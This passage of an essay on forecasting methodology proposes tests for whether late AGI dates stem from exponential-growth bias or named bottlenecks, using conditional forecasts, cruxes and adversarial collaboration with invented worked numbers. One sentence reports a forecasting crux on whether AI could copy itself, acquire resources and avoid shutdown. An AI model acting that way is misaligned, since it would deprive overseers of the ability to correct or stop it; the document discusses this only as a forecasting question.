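For the second test, experts would solve problems about compound interest or epidemics, with no mention of AI, and separately give their AGI dates. Their answers to the problems would give each expert a value of θ, the strength of the bias in Stango and Zinman's model. In that model, a biased forecaster's expected wait is the true wait divided by 1 − θ, so

log(expected wait) = log(wait implied by the trend) + log(1 / (1 − θ))

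The researcher can plot each expert's expected wait against that expert's value of 1 / (1 − θ), using logarithmic scales for both. If bias explains everything, the points lie around a line with a slope of 1, and experts with no bias say about 2030. If bias explains nothing, the line is flat, and experts with no bias say 2050 as often as the rest. A slope between 0 and 1 indicates how much each explanation contributes. For example, if the line gave 2047 for an unbiased expert and the panel's median was 2050, removing the bias would bring the median forward by about three years.

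This is more useful than a correlation coefficient, which could be close to zero because nearly all the experts were good at compounding. Such widespread skill would be strong evidence against the bias explanation, which produces a median of 2050 at the seven-month doubling time only if θ is about 0.83.

The main technical problem is noise, because people's scores depend on how a problem is worded. If half of the variation in measured scores is noise, the slope will come out at about half its true value. To correct for this, the researcher could give everyone two separate sets of problems and measure how consistent their scores are.

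Other causes are harder to rule out. Staff at the frontier laboratories might be both better at mental arithmetic and more optimistic about AI, without one causing the other. Comparing people within one profession would help, but an experiment would be better. A researcher could teach a random half of the experts to break growth into doublings, then check whether their AGI dates become earlier than the other half's. Teaching this method raised people's estimates in the Covid-19 study by Lammers and colleagues. The lesson should use an example from outside AI, or it will look like an argument for early dates.

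### Removing the obstacle on paper

In the third test, an expert names the obstacle she thinks will delay AGI most, then forecasts a date assuming it has been solved. If that obstacle was her reason for originally forecasting, say, 2050, her new date should be much earlier. If she chose 2050 by instinct and thought of the obstacle afterwards to defend it, her date should change much less.

Probabilities work better than dates here because the researcher can check that they fit together. Suppose, in an invented case, that an expert gives AGI by 2040 a 25% chance and names continual learning as the obstacle. She thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody solves it by the end of 2029, and a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 if they do. Her chance of AGI by 2040 if they don't has to be 10%, because

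0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

If she says 20% instead, her answers imply an overall chance of 32%, and she needs to change at least one of them. Either way, she thinks continual learning matters a lot.

An expert who misjudges growth might also bring her date forward, because any solved problem sounds like good news. Asking about an obstacle that shouldn't matter, such as robotics under LEAP's non-physical definition of AGI, would show how large this effect is. If an expert's date moves five years earlier when robotics improves and 15 years earlier when continual learning does, only the ten-year difference supports the bottleneck explanation.

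The obstacle the researcher removes also has to be narrower than AGI itself. Supposing that models generalise as well as people removes most of what is hard about AGI, so anyone would give an earlier date. A fairer condition is that companies can buy ten times as many chips at today's prices. An expert who expects three obstacles may not change her date when only one is removed, because the other two would still cause the delay. The researcher should also ask for a date with every named obstacle removed. If the expert still says 2045, she either hasn't given her real reason or doesn't know it.

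The LessWrong post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out a more general limit of conditional questions. People who disagree often see the world differently, and a list of events written by somebody else may not match how a forecaster thinks about the problem. Letting each forecaster name her own obstacle avoids some of this mismatch. The Forecasting Research Institute could start from the survey that produced LEAP's median of 2050, because that survey also asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040.

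#### A working model from economics

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this kind of survey. The researchers asked economists and other groups to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to say how likely each scenario was. A forecaster who expects little economic growth from AI might doubt that AI will improve, or might expect it to improve and not matter much. Forecasts conditional on each scenario can distinguish these beliefs in a way that a single overall forecast can't.

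The economists disagreed considerably about AI progress. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. But when Karger and colleagues split up the variance in forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about AI progress made up only 0.3%. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy made up 16.1%, and nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement was therefore about AI's effects rather than its progress. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about AI and not about the economics.

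An AGI version could replace the three scenarios with two, "somebody has solved continual learning by 2030" and "nobody has", and replace GDP growth with the AGI date. If experts mostly disagreed about whether the problem would be solved, research on continual learning could settle much of their dispute. If they agreed about that and still gave dates decades apart, their disagreement would have to come from something other than continual learning.

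Each scenario in the economic survey bundled progress in research, software and robotics, so two economists who imagined "rapid progress" may have had different things in mind. Some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues excluded between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because those answers implied impossible probability distributions. They also suspect that forecasters relied too much on historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. An AGI survey that displayed METR's chart could have the same problem.

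### Asking for the years in between

A single date doesn't reveal how a forecaster got there. Asking her to forecast the time horizon for several years along the way reveals much more. Four invented experts all start from a horizon of 40 hours at the end of 2026 and all expect 2,000 hours, or one working year, at the end of 2050. Their forecasts for the end of each year in between are very different:

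| How the expert thinks the horizon grows | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same number of hours every year | 200 | 370 | 780 | 1,180 |
| By doubling every four and a quarter years | 55 | 77 | 170 | 390 |
| At the seven-month rate at first, then with 23% fewer doublings each year than the year before | 200 | 520 | 1,400 | 1,830 |
| By doubling every seven months until the end of 2028, then about every ten years | 430 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |

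The expert whose forecast adds the same number of hours every year has the most extreme bias in Levy and Tasoff's model. The one who expects steady but very slow doubling fits Stango and Zinman's model. The one who expects growth to weaken steadily is damping the trend, without pointing to any particular obstacle. Only the expert whose forecast bends at the end of 2028 is predicting a bottleneck, and only if she can say what will happen then. "Developers will have used up the good text" is a reason that others can check, while "things always slow down" is another case of trend damping.

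A researcher would need each expert's forecasts for several years, since linear growth and steady damping give the same figure for 2028 here. The 2028 forecasts would also be useful because everybody could see two years later which was closest.

Answering these questions might change the expert's beliefs, because working through growth in steps reduces the bias. The researcher should therefore ask for the AGI date first, then the path, then the date again. If an expert moves her date from 2050 to 2038 after writing down her intermediate figures, she had probably misjudged the growth. If she keeps 2050 and adjusts the path to reach it, the researcher won't learn much from the test.

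Some sceptics expect the time horizon to keep doubling at a steady rate but think that a model with a year-long horizon still couldn't do most jobs. The survey therefore also has to ask how likely AGI would be at each horizon. A sceptic who expects a 2,000-hour horizon in 2030 but gives AGI only a 10% chance at that point doubts that the measure carries over to real work, and isn't misjudging exponential growth.

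The LEAP medians suggest a sharp slowdown after 2026, but they combine different people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has each panellist's forecasts, so it could check how many individuals expect that slowdown. It could also ask two readers who haven't seen the forecast dates to mark whether each written explanation names an obstacle, says when it will take effect, and says how long it will last. If experts with late dates usually name an obstacle and say when it will take effect, that supports the bottleneck explanation, though people can find good reasons after choosing a date.

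### Writing down what would change the date

The last test takes longer because its result depends on future events. An expert writes down the obstacle she cites, an observable event that would count as overcoming it, and a deadline. She also writes down her forecast if the event happens by then and her forecast if it doesn't. Recording these in advance prevents her from deciding afterwards that the event never mattered.

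The event has to be specific. For continual learning, it could be a version of the Epoch AI experiment in which models played a board game 30 times without improving. The question could be whether, by the end of 2027, any model plays an unfamiliar game clearly better in its last ten games than in its first ten, with no help beyond its own notes. An independent body would choose the game and keep it secret so no company could train a model on it.

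An optimist and a sceptic might answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2035 today | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Chance that a model passes the test by the end of 2027 | 60% | 25% | |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if a model passes | 80% | 44% | 36 points |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if no model passes | 55% | 12% | 43 points |

Either result would narrow the gap between the sceptic and the optimist. Both would shift their views in the same direction, but the one who was more surprised, the sceptic after a pass or the optimist after a failure, would shift further. Forecasters call a question like this a crux.

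Suppose a sceptic says she would raise her chance of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 44% if a model passed a test of continual learning, but when one passes, she raises it to only 22%. The lack of continual learning probably wasn't the main reason for her forecast. However, other news may justify the smaller change, since a war or a financial crisis could reasonably delay AGI. To allow for this, the researcher can compare her with sceptics who named a different obstacle. They saw the same news, so if continual learning mattered more to her, her forecast should have risen relative to theirs.

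Sarma and colleagues propose similar triggers for governments. They suggest revising the assumptions behind late dates if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The working-week horizon reported in November 2026 is close to the first trigger, although METR measures it at 50% success on self-contained tasks. A government that adopted this trigger would have to decide in advance what success rate counts, or officials could argue about it for years.

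### Getting both sides to agree on the tests

Sceptics and optimists have little reason to accept tests designed by the other side. One way round this is adversarial collaboration, in which scholars who disagree identify exactly where they differ, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, collect it jointly, and publish the result whoever turns out to be right. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits the method to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was frustrated by scholars talking past each other.

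Adversarial collaboration doesn't usually end with one side conceding. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried it, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs and 24% that nobody had. Another 41% said the answer was complicated, often because each theory turned out to hold in different circumstances.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They debated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse), not the date of AGI. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and met in pairs over video. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median sceptic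 put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

Over the debate, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes were not all due to the debate, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding.

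#### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly things that could happen by 2030. They turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and developed four in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

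One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer would narrow the gap by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. By a similar calculation, the invented board-game test would narrow the gap between optimist and sceptic by about a fifth. If real cruxes about AGI dates narrow disagreement as little as those about catastrophe, the fifth test will need many questions and many forecasters to show anything.

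Tests based on AI progress may still help separate the two explanations, because progress ought to matter more to a dispute about when AGI will arrive than to one about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People can agree about progress and still disagree about what AI would do to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux between people who were sceptical of catastrophe and people who were worried about it. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried.

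The collaboration also suggests that people disagree partly because they start from different assumptions, which isn't quite a bias or a bottleneck. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Someone with the sceptics' outlook might give a late AGI date without misjudging exponential growth or citing a bottleneck, and none of the tests above would change her estimate much.

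Participants also said they would revise considerably if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. It is still a problem for the fifth test, because an expert who revises after an obstacle is overcome may be doing so only because her colleagues did. Asking for revisions privately, before anyone sees the others' answers, would reduce this problem.

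In a related project, Conditional Trees, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their minds about human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions based on their answers. Eight forecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. A popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence provided 0.14% of the information that would come from knowing whether AI would cause human extinction, compared with 1.68% for a question about revenue from deep learning.

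Eight forecasters is a very small sample, and these questions concern extinction rather than AGI dates. Still, the comparison suggests that questions chosen because they are already popular may be poor tests of AGI forecasts. Interviewing experts first would transfer easily to AGI dates, although it takes a lot of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that researchers could check whether forecasters revise their forecasts as they said they would once questions start to resolve in 2030. This would apply the fifth test to risk. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus has opened four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the question about extinction, so the comparison need not depend on only eight people.

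### Combining two results

No single test is decisive, so a researcher would have to combine several. Suppose she starts by considering it equally likely that the gap between forecasts of 2030 and 2050 comes mostly from bias, mostly from bottlenecks, or about equally from both. She then runs two of the tests and finds that changing the format moves the median by four years and removing the named obstacle moves it by 15.

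She should have decided before the tests how likely such results would be under each possibility. The likelihoods below are invented:

| | Mostly bias | Mostly bottlenecks | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the tests | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that format moves the median by less than five years | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that removing the obstacle moves it by more than ten years | 30% | 70% | 60% |
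| The two chances multiplied | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| Probability after the tests | 10% | 63% | 27% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 89%. (The equal starting probabilities cancel out.) The same likelihoods also give the answer for every other combination of results:

| Shift from format | Shift from removing the obstacle | Mostly bias | Mostly bottlenecks | Both equally |
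|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 10% | 63% | 27% |
| Large | Small | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Large | Large | 30% | 20% | 51% |
| Small | Small | 34% | 39% | 26% |

If neither test changes the experts' dates much, the researcher learns almost nothing about which of the three is right. She should consider whether the experts had another reason for their dates, such as a habit of giving round numbers or a belief that large changes are always slow.

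Her conclusion depends on the likelihoods, which are only judgements. If she thinks experts have seen METR's chart too often for the format to matter, she might give a small shift a 60% chance even if late dates come mostly from bias. The probability of "mostly bottlenecks" then falls from 63% to 57%. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the two test results are independent under either explanation, which may not hold if the same experts take both tests. Experts who like to appear consistent might refuse to change their dates in either test, and two small shifts would then be little more evidence than one.

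### Applying the tests to optimists

Optimists can also misjudge growth, by extending a curve that is about to flatten, so they should take the same tests. An optimist who has mostly looked at logarithmic charts might overestimate growth. If her date moves later when she sees the same trend expressed as a doubling time, she had been misreading the chart. Teaching forecasters to count doublings would test early and late dates equally well.

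The third test needs a small change for optimists, who may not name an obstacle. The researcher could instead ask an optimist when she would expect AGI if a particular limit appeared, such as AI companies' computing power growing only as fast as the economy from the end of 2027. If she expects AGI in early 2028, she could reasonably keep her date, but if she expects it in 2032, she should move it later or explain what would replace the missing compute.

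It is also fair to ask optimists what ceiling or stopping condition they have in mind. The forum post on time horizons gives one, the point at which reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Schrittwieser's argument that it would be very surprising if improvement stopped now is less useful here, because he doesn't say what measurement would show that it had.

An optimist should also say in advance how much later her date would be if the trend slowed. Suppose she expects the time horizon to be 40 hours in November 2026 and to double every four months after that, and she counts a horizon of 2,000 hours as AGI. She then expects 320 hours in November 2027 and AGI in about October 2028. If the horizon is only 130 hours in November 2027, it has been doubling every seven months. At that rate it will reach 2,000 hours in early 2030, so she should make her date about a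 year and a half later. If she still says 2028, she is ignoring a slowdown in the trend she relied on. Similarly, a sceptic who keeps saying 2050 may be ignoring the removal of an obstacle.

One low measurement wouldn't be enough to require this, because 320 hours is only about two and a half times 130, while the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom. The optimist and the researcher would have to agree beforehand on how many models must fall short, and on which tasks, to count as a slowdown. The sceptic's rule for deciding when AI has overcome an obstacle should be just as strict.
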